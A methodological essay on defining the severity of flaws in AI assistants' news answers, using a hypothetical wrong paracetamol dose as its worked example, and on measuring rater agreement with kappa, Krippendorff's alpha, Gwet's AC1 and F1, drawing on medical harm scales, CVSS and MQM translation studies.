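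The journalists were not asked to rate refusals, tone or language, so these flaws could count toward the 45% only if they also affected a rated criterion such as accuracy or context. Auditors who consider these flaws important need a separate criterion and severity definition for each.

### Distance, consequence and effort

Suppose someone asks in Finnish how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the assistant answers in Finnish that the maximum is 6 g, when the usual limit is 4 g. The answer also has language errors (a wrong case ending and English word order) and a dead link. The next table shows the severity of these three flaws when graded by distance from a correct answer, by likely consequence for the user, and by the effort it takes to notice or repair them.

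| Flaw | Distance | Consequence | Effort to notice | Effort to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 g instead of 4 g | Medium (50% too high) | Serious (possible liver damage) | High (the figure looks plausible) | Low (one digit) |
| Clumsy grammar | Small | None (the meaning is clear) | None for a Finnish speaker | Low |
| Dead link | Hard to say | Slight, but the user can't check the dose | Low (one click) | Medium (someone must find a working source) |

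To rate an error by its distance from the correct answer, the rater only needs to know that answer and doesn't have to guess what users will do. But distance ignores the direction of the error. If the correct maximum dose is 4 g, stated maximums of 2 g and 6 g are equally far off, but the 2 g error would only leave someone with a worse headache. Distance also ignores plausibility. A stated maximum of 40 g is much further off, but many people would notice that this means 80 tablets. For most facts, there is no distance to measure, as when ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in May 2025 that the pope was Francis rather than Leo XIV.

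Rating errors by their consequences correctly ranks the wrong dose as the most severe, but the rater has to imagine a user. Most people who read the answer will take two tablets and stay well below either limit. Someone with a bad toothache might take 6 g a day while waiting to see a dentist. A rater who imagines the typical user may rate the error as less severe than one who imagines the person with the toothache, so the definition has to specify which user to consider.

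A severity definition also has to specify whether harm must be likely or only possible. Researchers who study real incidents have a similar problem judging harm. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners and the study team agreed in only 69% of 335 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred. The practitioners often saw harm where the team saw poor care that had not harmed the patient. Raters in an audit have no outcome to examine, because nobody has acted on the answer yet.

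One flaw can change the consequences of another. For example, a dead link in an answer about medication is a small annoyance if the stated dose is correct, but if the dose is wrong, the dead link removes the easiest way to discover the mistake. An auditor has to tell raters whether to grade each flaw as if the rest of the answer were correct.

Rating errors by the effort needed to repair them makes sense for translations, which somebody usually corrects before publication. But an assistant's answer goes straight to the user, and the 6 g would count as a trivial flaw by this measure. The effort needed to notice an error is a more useful measure, because readers can at least spot an obvious mistake. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April 2025, which would probably have made a reader suspicious. But if effort to notice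 were the only criterion, a wrong middle initial in a minister's name would be a grave error, because hardly anyone would spot it.

When an assistant answers the public, severity is best defined mainly by the likely consequence of an error. Auditors who also want to know how hard the errors were to notice can ask about that separately.

### The EBU's wording

The EBU's general test, "a material or significant impact" on the aspect under review, is partly circular because it uses "significant" to explain "significant". That leaves only "material" to explain it. In accounting, an error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. That test is usable, but the EBU's rule refers only to an aspect of the answer, such as sourcing, and not to anyone who relies on the answer. A dead link has a material impact on the sourcing of the paracetamol answer because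 it is the only link, but its direct consequence for the user is slight. Two careful raters could therefore grade it differently, depending on whether they were thinking of the sourcing or the user.

The accuracy rule covers errors that could materially mislead the reader. It is better because it specifies both a person and an effect. The 6 g figure clearly qualifies. But the lower grade is for inaccuracies that "would not" materially mislead, so an error that could mislead someone but probably wouldn't fits both grades.

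"Materially" also doesn't specify what the reader needs to be right about. Perplexity told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Putin had been president for 25 years, a figure that includes his four years as prime minister. LRT's evaluator called this "fundamentally wrong". Another rater might argue that the reader has still understood the main point, because Putin was in charge the whole time. The rule allows both positions. If it added that a wrong answer to the question itself is always significant, this error would count as significant, because the question was how long Putin had been president.

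The EBU automatically failed any answer without a direct link, a rule that required no interpretation and had a large effect. About 42% of Gemini's answers, or roughly 280, had no direct link. These made up a third of the 848 significant sourcing issues across all four assistants. The journalists might have failed many of these answers even without the rule.

A fixed rule like this one fails some harmless answers and also misses cases that are as bad for the user as the ones it catches. The paracetamol answer would pass an automatic check for links, because a dead link still contains "http", and a rater would have to decide how to treat it. The Toolkit's category for hallucinated links covers only pages that have never existed, so the rater would have to find out whether the page had once been there.

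### How well people agree about harm

Hospitals have much more experience with grading consequences. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes a Harm Scale for incidents such as falls and medication errors. Version 1.2 has five levels, from no harm to death.

Williams and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales*, tested two versions of the scale with written scenarios. They sent a survey with the old version to 921 hospital quality and safety managers in 2011, and one with the revised version to 13,280 managers in 2012. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the revised one. With either version, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same level in three of the nine scenarios.

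The revision mostly changed which categories managers found hard to tell apart. They had trouble telling "injury limited to additional treatment" from "temporary harm" in the old version, and moderate harm from mild or severe harm in the new one. More experienced managers did somewhat better with the new version, at 0.58.

Giving all raters the same training did not produce high agreement either. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists rated 400 case descriptions with the AHRQ scale after a standardised training session, and kappa was again 0.51. The researchers used a different variant of kappa, so the match is partly a coincidence. Raters agreed most when the patient had died and least when the harm was mild. This is a problem for auditors, who set their threshold somewhere between trivial and grave, where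 no event is as clear as a death.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, found a kappa of only 0.21 among 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals who graded nine scenarios on a seven-level scale. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% chose moderate harm, 23% severe harm, and 36% the highest level, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death. A mislabelled specimen can have no consequences or lead to the wrong operation, and the nurses apparently made different assumptions about what would happen next. The harm from an assistant's wrong answer also depends on what happens next. Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) also found relatively poor agreement when nurses applied AHRQ's definitions to error scenarios.

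Agreement can be better when raters may set aside cases they cannot judge. For *Getting the whole story*, two researchers excluded reports with too little information about harm, then graded the harm in 101 patient-reported events and reached a kappa of 0.63. They used a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, it is sensible to let raters answer "don't know" instead of guessing, as long as the auditor publishes how often they give that answer.

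### Decision questions

An auditor can ask raters several narrow questions and derive the severity grade from their replies, instead of asking for one overall judgement. For accuracy, the questions might be whether a statement was false on the day the assistant gave it, whether it concerned what the user had asked, and whether a reader who believed it might act differently. Raters who disagree about the grade can then see which questions they answered differently.

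The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used in computer security, takes this idea very far. An analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a security hole, such as whether an attacker needs a victim to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which is then converted into a severity level.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate four security holes each, and found that the narrower questions did not guarantee agreement. One hole let an attacker plant malicious code on a website, where it would run whenever someone visited the page. Raters had to decide whether this attack requires a victim to do something. According to the official examples, it does, because the victim has to open the page, but only 58% of the raters said so. Their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where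 1 is perfect.

Agreement was nearly as poor on "Scope", which covers whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. About 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes, whichever vulnerability they were rating. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. The organisation that maintains CVSS later dropped Scope in version 4.

Raters also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. When 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% changed the severity level of at least one, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions and vulnerabilities that experts found difficult, so these numbers are probably worse than the average for CVSS, but a severity definition also has to help raters decide borderline cases.

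Some disagreements arise because raters have different events in mind. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), which lists this among several reasons for conflicting scores, gives the example of a single entry that covered two attacks, one difficult and one easy. The organisation responsible for the entry scored the attack with the greater impact, whereas others might have combined the two. Raters auditing an assistant can disagree in the same way if one has the typical user in mind and another has the user with the toothache in mind.

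Raters may also be working from different facts. When CERT/CC's *Evaluation of draft trees* pilot-tested a set of decision questions for security holes, the analysts fixed in advance what evidence they would all treat as true. An auditor testing a definition can likewise give every rater the correct facts along with the answer, so that any remaining disagreement is about the definition rather than the raters' research.

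One drawback of decision questions is that raters who dislike the resulting grade can go back and change their answers. One of Wunder and colleagues' participants felt that a vulnerability deserved a low score and admitted giving a false answer about how attackers could reach it to get that score. Such a rating looks more objective than an overall judgement but is less honest. Hiding the grade until the rater has finished and providing a box for objections may help.

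### Examples and fixed rules

Boundary examples, which show a flaw just above the line and another just below it, can settle cases that a general definition leaves open, but only if raters look at them. CVSS has 29 official examples, and one would have answered the question about the malicious website. But 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never consulted the official documents, which are spread over three files.

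Participants who used the documents while rating gave more correct answers. Neither years of CVSS experience nor self-rated knowledge of the documents made a measurable difference. Participants chose whether to use the documents, so careful people may have been more likely to open them. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation. Even so, putting the examples on the rating form, next to the relevant question, takes almost no effort.

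Raters can also take examples too literally. If the only example of a significant error is a wrong dose, they may fail an answer for a wrong dose in an anecdote about Victorian medicine and overlook a wrong court deadline. A pair of cases that differ in only one detail is more helpful because it shows how that detail changes the rating.

The best evidence for detailed rules comes from a small Dutch study. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013) had two teams, each with a physician and a pharmacist, search the records of the same 25 patients for harm from medicines. The teams graded severity with criteria from the US National Cancer Institute, which describe the levels separately for each kind of event. Agreement between the teams, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for severity, 0.38 for whether the event was preventable, and 0.19 for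 whether a medicine had caused it. Klopotowska and colleagues think the explicit criteria may explain the difference, which is plausible because the same people made all three judgements.

Several things made the 0.85 easier to reach, though. It covers only events that both teams had found, and kappa for whether an event had occurred at all was just 0.24. The calculation also reduced the five severity levels to two, serious and not serious. In the full study of 250 patients, 44% of the events consisted only of an abnormal laboratory value, which can be graded with a numerical threshold. Assistants' answers have flaws of this kind too, such as wrong doses and missing links, but a rater can't use a threshold to decide whether Copilot should have mentioned the diver.

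A good definition therefore combines the methods. It can use fixed rules for the few flaws whose severity hardly depends on the circumstances, a consequence test for all other flaws, and examples where the test is hardest to apply.

### A sample definition for accuracy

The following wording is untested, so an auditor should try it on a small set of answers first. It applies only to false statements. Missing context, poor sources, tone and language would need separate definitions.

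| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| No issue | Every statement that the rater checked was correct on the date of the answer. |
| Minor | At least one statement was false, but a reader who believed it would still have the right answer to the question and no reason to act differently. |
| Significant | A reader who believed the answer would have a wrong answer to the question, or might do something about their health, safety, money or legal position that they would not have done with the correct facts. |

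The instructions for raters would be:

- Imagine an adult without special knowledge who believes the answer and does not open the links.
- Grade a dose above the recommended maximum as significant, however few readers are likely to take that much.
- If you cannot establish the facts, choose "don't know".
- If you cannot decide between minor and significant, choose significant and tick "borderline". (The auditor can then calculate the result with and without these cases.)

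The 6 g of paracetamol is significant under the second instruction. Perplexity's statement to Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy is also significant. The law does not regulate surrogacy, so the answer might lead a couple to give up a plan that was not illegal.

The two boundary cases use Copilot's mistake about the size of NATO:

- Just below the line: a user asks what NATO does. The answer describes the alliance correctly but gives it 30 members instead of 32. This is minor, because the user still knows what NATO does.
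- Just above the line: a user asks how many members NATO has, and the answer is 30. This is significant, even though the number is only two off, because it is what the user wanted to know.

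## Measuring agreement on severity

Once two raters have independently graded the same answers, an auditor can measure their agreement with any of several statistics, which can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the number of answers that two raters graded alike, divided by the number they both graded. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement is due to chance. As Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), two people who choose grades at random agree on half of the items if there are two grades and on a third if there are three, so percent agreement favours coarse scales. It also rises when one grade is very common. Two raters who each gave "no issue" to a random 95% of the answers would agree on 90.5% of them.

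Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater assigned grades at random while keeping their own share of each grade. Suppose rater A finds a significant issue in 30 of 100 answers, rater B finds one in 40, and they agree on 70 answers. By chance, both would choose "significant" for 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the answers and a lower grade for 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. Pe is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35. The raters achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

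*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that Pe is derived from a model of how raters would assign grades if they had no real agreement, rather than observed. Different models give different coefficients, and much of the dispute about agreement statistics is about which model makes sense.

### Near misses and wide disagreements

If one journalist finds no issue in an answer and another finds a significant one, at least one of them has probably missed something or misunderstood the criterion. If one chooses "some issues" and the other "significant issues", they may have seen the same flaw and differed only about whether it was material. Ordinary kappa treats these two disagreements as equal, so an ordered scale needs a statistic that gives more weight to wider disagreements.

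Weighted kappa does this by giving each pair of grades a distance, from 0 for identical grades to 1 for the two ends of the scale:

weighted κ = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between the two raters' grades, and De is the average distance expected by chance. On a three-level scale, neighbouring grades are 0.5 apart with linear weights and 0.25 apart with quadratic weights, which square the distance.

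The next table compares two invented pairs of raters. The raters in each pair grade the same 100 answers. Every rater marks 20 answers "no issues", 35 "some issues" and 45 "significant issues", which is close to the overall mix in the EBU/BBC study. The raters in each pair disagree on 20 answers. In one pair, ten disagreements are between "no issues" and "some issues" and ten are between "some issues" and "significant issues". In the other pair, all 20 are between "no issues" and "significant issues".

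| Statistic | Disagreements one level apart | Disagreements two levels apart |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kappa for "significant" against the rest | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The choice of weights is a value judgement, like the choice of penalty points for translation errors. Quadratic weights count one two-level disagreement as much as four one-level disagreements, so kappa can be high even when raters often disagree at the most important boundary. The raters for *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), who scored AI models for geographic data, often disagreed about access and deployment, but always between levels 2 and 3. Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.912, and the paper treats the disagreements as minor. If an audit's pass/fail line ran between those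 two levels, each of these disagreements would change a verdict. An auditor who publishes the share of answers with a significant issue should therefore report kappa for whether an answer has a significant issue, as in the last row of the table, alongside any weighted figure.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa:

α = 1 − Do / De

Krippendorff's alpha calculates the expected disagreement, De, from all the raters' grades pooled together, rather than from each rater's grades separately. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and six are 1. Two labels drawn at random from these 20 differ with a probability of 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442. The observers differed on 0.4 of the items, so alpha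 is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 ≈ 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

Pooled coefficients suit an audit in which one journalist grades each answer, because the auditor wants to know how another journalist would have graded it. Artstein and Poesio recommend them for this reason, though they add that the choice rarely matters much. For example, if rater A fails 40 of 100 answers and rater B fails 20 of those 40 and no others, kappa is 0.55 and alpha, which is pooled, is 0.53.

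Krippendorff's alpha is practical for audits because it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and audits seldom have the same people grade every answer. Answers with only one rating drop out of the calculation. If the auditor treats "don't know" as a missing rating, the hardest answers may drop out, which would make alpha higher than it should be.

Alpha also depends on the distance between grades. Krippendorff's version for ordered scales counts the ratings between the midpoints of two grades and squares the result. In the example with 20, 35 and 45 answers per grade, the two raters together gave 40, 70 and 90 ratings, so "none" and "some" are 55 ratings apart, "some" and "significant" 80, and "none" and "significant" 135. Alpha is then 0.84 for the pair with near misses and 0.37 for the pair with wide disagreements. But these distances change with the mix of grades.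 In a language with few significant issues, the distance from "some" to "significant" would be smaller, and the same disagreement would count differently. Fixing the distances in advance is therefore safer when comparing languages.

### When significant issues are rare

Suppose two raters grade 100 answers in Danish and two others grade 100 answers in Greek. Both pairs agree on 90 answers.

| | Danish | Greek |
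|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose "significant" | 5 | 40 |
| Only rater A did | 5 | 5 |
| Only rater B did | 5 | 5 |
| Neither did | 85 | 50 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement (Pe) | 0.82 | 0.505 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The Danish raters each passed 90% of the answers, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Their actual agreement was 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18. The Greek raters' agreement was nearly 40 points above chance, out of a possible total of almost 50.

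Artstein and Poesio consider the low value justified, though some researchers call this a paradox. They show that when both raters choose the rare grade equally often, kappa equals the share of one rater's significant answers that the other also marked significant, minus the share of the first rater's remaining answers that the other marked significant. For the Danish answers this is 5/10 − 5/90 ≈ 0.44, and for the Greek answers 40/45 − 5/55 ≈ 0.80. The Danish raters confirmed only half of each other's significant issues, although they agreed on 90% of answers overall. Slides by Artstein (2012) give an extreme example in which two coders sort 1,000 cases into "normal" and "paranoid" and agree on 990, all of them normal. Each calls five cases paranoid, but never the same ones, and the coefficient is about −0.005.

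A low kappa does not show that the Danish raters are less careful, because kappa also depends on how common significant issues are. Suppose raters each catch 90% of the significant issues, wrongly fail 5% of the other answers, and make these mistakes independently. Their kappa is about 0.73 if 45% of the answers have a significant issue, and 0.41 if only 5% do. Readers therefore cannot compare kappa across languages with different error rates unless the auditor also publishes the four counts in the table. Error rates differed widely between the sets in the EBU/BBC study.

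Kappa is useless when one rater gives every item the same grade, because the expected agreement then equals the observed agreement and kappa is exactly zero. This happened when raters graded geospatial models on one attribute. They agreed on 13 of 14 models, but kappa was 0.00.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid these low values. In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet objects that kappa's Pe is a probability of agreement only if the raters grade independently, and raters who mostly agree plainly don't. Gwet instead assumes that raters are certain about some answers and toss a fair coin for the others, so they agree by luck on half of the answers for which at least one of them tossed a coin.

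Nobody can see how many answers that is, so Gwet estimates the share from the mix of grades, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the two raters marked as significant. The estimate is 1 when they marked half of the answers and close to 0 when they marked hardly any. Half of it gives the new expected agreement:

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2π(1 − π)

For the Danish answers, Pe is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88. For the Greek answers, Pe is 0.495 and AC1 is 0.80. The Danish raters now look better than the Greek ones.

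Some evidence favours AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The pair with the lowest kappa, 0.565, had an AC1 of 0.757. Wongpakaran and colleagues count it as a strength that AC1 stays close to percent agreement, although percent agreement is the measure that AC1 is meant to correct.

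Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make a stronger case against AC1. They show that 2π(1 − π) is also the probability that two independent raters with the same habits will disagree. For a given percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one grade becomes more common, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. AC1 can be high even when the raters never fail the same answer. If that had happened with the Danish raters, and each had failed ten answers, percent agreement would be 80%, kappa −0.11 and AC1 0.76. An auditor who saw only the AC1 would probably accept these ratings, although neither rater had confirmed any significant issue the other found.

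AC1 is thus no better than kappa for comparing languages, and its errors make agreement look better than kappa's do. Some studies publish several measures. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1. For a pass/fail grade, the four counts are even more useful, because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

### Noticing a flaw and grading it

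Two journalists can give an answer the same grade for different reasons. One may report a significant accuracy issue because of a wrong date, and the other because of a wrong name. The statistics above would count this as perfect agreement, so to find out whether raters see the same flaws, the auditor has to compare the flaws they reported.

Suppose raters A and B each mark 40 flaws in the same answers. They have 20 flaws in common, and they grade 16 of these alike. The usual measure of agreement on the marks is F1, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes as treating one rater's marks as the correct ones and scoring the other's against them. The result is the same whichever rater serves as the standard:

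F1 = 2 × shared flaws / (A's flaws + B's flaws)

The F1 score for noticing flaws is 2 × 20 / 80 = 0.50. Of the 20 shared flaws, 16 received the same grade, so grading agreement is 16 / 20 = 80%. If a match requires both the same flaw and the same grade, F1 is 2 × 16 / 80 = 0.40, which is the product of the other two figures.

A combined score of 0.40 could also come from two raters who each report 40 flaws and have 32 in common, but give the same severity to only 16 of those 32. Their noticing F1 is 0.80 and their grading agreement is 50%. These raters need a better definition of severity, whereas A and B need more time or better access to the facts. An auditor who publishes only the combined score cannot tell which remedy to try.

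In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) similarly separate locating errors from rating their severity. They first calculate F1 by counting any two marks that overlap by at least one character as a match, whatever their severity, and then calculate it separately for minor and major errors.

F1 does not correct for chance agreement, and kappa is hard to apply here because nobody can count the flaws that neither rater marked. The missing correction matters less when flaws are rare, because the second term in the subtraction for the Danish answers almost disappears and what is left is the same as F1.

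The 80% figure needs more caution because obvious flaws are more likely to be noticed by both raters and may also be easier to grade. The Dutch teams' kappa of 0.85 for the severity of harm from medicines may be higher for the same reason. To test grading on subtler flaws, an auditor can give both raters a finished list of flaws and ask them only for grades.

### Character-level F1

Raters who have noticed the same error may still highlight different amounts of text. Character-level F1 takes this into account by comparing their marks letter by letter. It suits data in which each error has a start, an end and a severity, as in WMT's *Task 2* (2023), a competition in which software had to find translation errors. As Riley, Deutsch and colleagues explain in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a character that both raters marked earns half a point if they chose different severities:

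character F1 = 2 × (S + D/2) / (A + B)

S is the number of characters that both raters marked with the same severity, D is the number that both marked but with different severities, and A and B are the total numbers of characters each rater marked.

For example, an answer about NATO contains the outdated sentence "It has 30 members." Rater A marks the whole sentence, which has 18 characters including spaces, and rater B marks only "30 members", which has ten. If both call the error major, the score is 2 × 10 / 28 ≈ 0.71. If B calls it minor, the ten shared characters count for only five points and the score falls to 0.36. But if both call it major and B marks only "30", the score is 0.20, which is lower than when they disagreed about severity, even though they now agree on both the mistake and its severity.

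Character F1 partly measures how much text raters tend to mark, and it gives long marks more weight than short ones, regardless of how serious the errors are. Instructions about how much text to mark would reduce this problem. Half credit for a severity mismatch is a convention, and no evidence shows that a mismatch is half as bad as a missed error. Missing context is also hard to compare because there is no text to highlight. Raters have to describe what is missing, and someone has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same gap.

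### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.667 as the lowest value that allows tentative conclusions. Both limits come from content analysis, in which people code newspaper articles and other texts for researchers to compare. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 limit to a 1980 book by Krippendorff, who observed that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below that value. Carletta had recommended both limits to computational linguists in 1996. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff was very cautious about the lower limit and later regarded 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose.

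Medical researchers are more lenient than Krippendorff. Many use Landis and Koch's scale, on which kappa is "moderate" above 0.4 and "substantial" above 0.6. The values of around 0.5 for hospital harm scales are moderate on that scale but inadequate by Krippendorff's standard.

Almaghout and colleagues, whose human annotators mostly fell short of an alpha of 0.667, suggest that this limit may be unrealistic for error annotation because the task is difficult and subjective. That is a reasonable explanation for low agreement, but it does not make the ratings more dependable. A better reason to doubt a fixed limit is that an alpha that is harmless for one purpose can make the ratings useless for another.

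Reidsma and Carletta trained a neural network on labels from simulated coders who made mistakes. Random mistakes did little harm, even when kappa was low, because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. But when a coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test results overstated its performance. In one setting this happened at a kappa above 0.8.

Audits face a similar problem. In the Greek example, both raters report significant issues in 45% of answers, and kappa is 0.80. If rater A had failed and rater B had passed all ten answers on which they disagree, kappa would still be 0.80, but A would report significant issues in 50% of answers and B in 40%. Auditors should therefore check the direction of disagreements, whichever threshold they use. They can also compare their result with the agreement that experienced raters reach on the same answers.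 James reports a similar proposal to judge agreement against a repetition of the study instead of a universal limit.

### How many answers to rate twice

An agreement figure based on a sample of answers has a margin of error. The standard error of percent agreement follows the same formula as that of any other share, and is 3 percentage points for 90 agreements in 100 answers. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 84% to 96%. For kappa, a rough standard error is

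√(Po(1 − Po)/n) / (1 − Pe)

Dividing by 1 − Pe makes kappa very uncertain when significant issues are rare. For the Greek answers, the standard error is 0.03 / 0.495 ≈ 0.06, and the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.92. For the Danish answers, the standard error is 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17, and the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. The Danish interval is somewhat too wide because the formula treats Pe as known. A fuller calculation gives 0.16 to 0.73, which still ranges from poor to respectable agreement.

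Alpha has no such formula, so researchers use the bootstrap. With 100 double-rated answers, they draw 100 answers at random, allowing repeats, and calculate alpha for them. They do this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several assistants answered each question, researchers should draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question tend to be difficult in the same way. Almaghout and colleagues drew whole source segments with all their translations when comparing agreement.

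An auditor can use the same formula to work out how many answers to rate twice. Estimating kappa to within 0.10 would take about 140 answers like the Greek ones but about 1,070 like the Danish ones (still more than 800 by the fuller calculation). Artstein and Poesio report a less demanding rule from Krippendorff, which requires enough items to produce at least five chance agreements in each category. For the grade "significant", that means about 25 Greek answers or 500 Danish ones.

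A smaller sample may be enough if the auditor only wants to show that agreement exceeds some minimum. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* took its sample size of 59 from a published table to test whether kappa was above 0.50. But so few cases are enough only if the true kappa is well above the minimum.

If the EBU/BBC team had collected a second rating for every tenth answer and the journalists had agreed on 80% of those answers, the margin of error on the agreement rate would have been about 5 percentage points either way. That is good enough for the study as a whole, but each set would have had only about 12 answers with two ratings, and a margin of 23 points. Even with a second rating for every answer in a set, the margin would have been 7 points.

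Auditors can learn more from the same number of second ratings by oversampling answers that the first rater failed, since these contain most of the information about significant issues. They then have to weight the results back to the true mix of answers. If half of the Danish sample came from answers that rater A had failed, the unweighted percent agreement would be 72% instead of 90%.

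## How far human and automated raters agree in practice

Translation researchers have measured how well raters agree on errors for more than a decade. Their raters usually agree on individual errors far less than Krippendorff's thresholds require, but they often still rank translation systems in the same order. An audit that publishes a failure rate also needs raters who would report roughly the same number of serious flaws.

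### The first MQM studies

Lommel and colleagues tested MQM in 2014 and obtained kappas between raters of only 0.25 to 0.34, according to *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018). Lommel and colleagues compared annotations word by word, so two raters who found the same error counted as partly disagreeing if one highlighted more words.

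To avoid this problem, Klubička and colleagues compared whole sentences. Two native speakers of Croatian, both with degrees in English linguistics and experience with MQM, annotated three machine translations of each of 100 English sentences. Kappa was 0.51 for whether a sentence contained an error of a given type and 0.64 for whether it contained any error. These values somewhat overstate how well the annotators would agree independently, because they occasionally discussed difficult sentences. The annotators did not grade severity, so the values don't measure agreement on it.

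The two annotators agreed least on the best system's translations. Their kappa on whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the weakest system and 0.51 for the strongest, which made about half as many errors. The researchers suspect that errors in fluent text are more debatable. One annotator reported 771 errors, 30% more than the other's 595, but both ranked the three systems in the same order.

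Freitag and colleagues, whose MQM scheme has the weights 5 and 1, found larger differences between professional translators. Each of their six raters per language pair annotated a similar number of segments from every system, so the raters' average penalties should have been similar. The averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment for English into German, and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese into English, where the strictest rater deducted 79% more than the most lenient. For fluency errors alone, one rater deducted more than three times as much as another.

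Freitag and colleagues consider these differences between raters "not severe", which is right for their purpose of ranking systems. Every rater annotated all ten versions of a document, so a strict rater was strict with all the systems and the ranking hardly suffered. But the eight machine translations from Chinese had averages from 5.03 to 5.85, a much smaller spread than that between raters. An estimate of how many errors such a system makes would therefore have depended more on the rater than on the system.

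Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, later calculated kappa for Freitag and colleagues' published English–German annotations. Segment-level kappa was only 0.21, and 0.23 for a similar data set from 2021. In their own study, pairs of experts annotated 200 sentences for each of eight translation tasks. Kappa ranged from 0.23 for Hindi into Chinese to 0.54 for English into Chinese, averaging 0.35. The experts had first completed two practice rounds with feedback. A second pair of experts then saw and revised the first pair's work. Yan and colleagues credit this process for the relatively good agreement, but it also means the ratings may not have been fully independent.

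A pilot test from the same study suggests that complicated error categories are only part of the problem. Six experts only had to choose the better translation in each of 40 pairs. Any two experts agreed on between 50% and 83% of the pairs, with an average of 62%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

### Seventy language pairs

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple ran the largest test so far. They collected MQM annotations for 70 language pairs, using web texts of several paragraphs, and added public data from two WMT competitions. For their own texts, a vendor hired native speakers of each target language, and two people annotated each translation. Each language pair had between 3 and 26 annotators.

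Alpha for the MQM scores was below 0.667 for nearly all 70 language pairs. The exceptions were translations into English from Russian, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Agreement was lowest for the 32 pairs without English. All 32 combine major languages such as German, French, Japanese and Portuguese, although the team describes most of them as "low-resource" pairs. A shortage of people who regularly translate in these pairs, such as from Korean into Chinese, seems a more likely explanation for the low agreement than a shortage of speakers.

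The next table shows how well human raters agreed on errors in the three data sets, measured by F1. Two marks counted as a match if they overlapped at all, but in the rows for major and minor errors they also had to have the same severity.

| | WMT 2023, 2 pairs (MQM) | Apple's texts, 70 pairs (MQM) | WMT 2025, 14 pairs (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
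| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Texts without errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

On the WMT data, raters agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, as one would expect if serious errors are easier to notice. On Apple's 70 pairs, they agreed more on minor errors, so auditors cannot assume that raters will agree on major ones. The difference may come from the annotators, the texts or the number of major errors, and the published figures do not separate these causes.

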